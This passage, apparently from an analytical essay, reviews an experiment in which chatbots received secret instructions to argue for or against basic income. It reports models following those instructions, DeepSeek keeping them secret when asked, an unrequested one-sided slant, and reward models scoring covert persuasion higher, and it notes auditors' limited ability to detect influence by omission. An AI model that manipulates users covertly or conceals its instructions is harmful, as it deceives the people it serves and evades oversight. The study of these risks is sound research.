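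These studies also show that the knowledge doesn't stop a model from using such tactics when its instructions reward persuasion. A model that can produce typical cases of manipulation may still not know what a particular person counts as manipulation. For example, if each user agrees with the majority in 80% of borderline cases, a model that has learned the majority's view perfectly will still be wrong about a given user in one borderline case out of five. To test Herd's premise directly, researchers would have to compare a model's judgements with those of the people it was advising. Measuring agreement with a panel of raters would test something closer to the view of Dai's overseer, who approved of a religious conversion that the user would have rejected.

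The basic-income experiment provides some evidence about how models handle a secret instruction. Its users could choose between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In simulated conversations, DeepSeek argued its assigned side in 45 of 60 cases and Claude in 53 of 60. DeepSeek also kept its instructions secret when asked. Anthropic's disclosure test evidently didn't lead Claude to refuse. Claude might have failed to recognise the instruction as a request for manipulation, thought a sentence or two was harmless, or given more weight to the developer's wishes than to the user's. Only the first explanation would count against Herd's premise, but any of them would leave the user unprotected.

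A model may also influence people in ways it hasn't detected and so can't disclose. Velez and colleagues gave the models mirror-image instructions to argue for or against basic income, and tuned them so that both sides would come up equally often. But people in the group hearing arguments for the policy had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those hearing arguments against it. The arguments against often began by conceding the policy's benefits, while those in favour often mentioned no drawbacks, a difference nobody had asked for. If asked about its purpose, the chatbot could describe its instruction truthfully and still leave out the slant it had added.

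If a business wants its assistant to persuade people, training the assistant on users' ratings may favour the covert methods that a disclosure test forbids. The researchers took 437 messages to which the chatbot had given a covertly persuasive reply, generated openly persuasive replies to the same messages, and scored both with a reward model. The covert replies scored higher on average, which is unsurprising because someone who asks for help with a household budget doesn't want a lecture on basic income.

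### Assistants with more opportunities

The 1-point result is a risky basis for concluding that hidden persuasion will stay weak. The experiment made persuasion easier than usual in some ways, because few Americans have firm opinions about basic income and the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. It made persuasion harder in others, because the instruction was deliberately restrained, participants knew they might encounter persuasive information, and nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade. Stronger models than DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 were also available before the end of 2026.

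The chatbot's main difficulty was having to wait for a suitable conversation. An assistant that chooses its principal's news, summarises his email and decides which options to show him has many more opportunities, and it can influence him without making any argument. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could detect it by sending the same questions repeatedly and looking for political changes in the answers. This would work less well on an assistant that influences people by what it leaves out of a personal summary, because an auditor would need to see the messages the assistant had to choose from.
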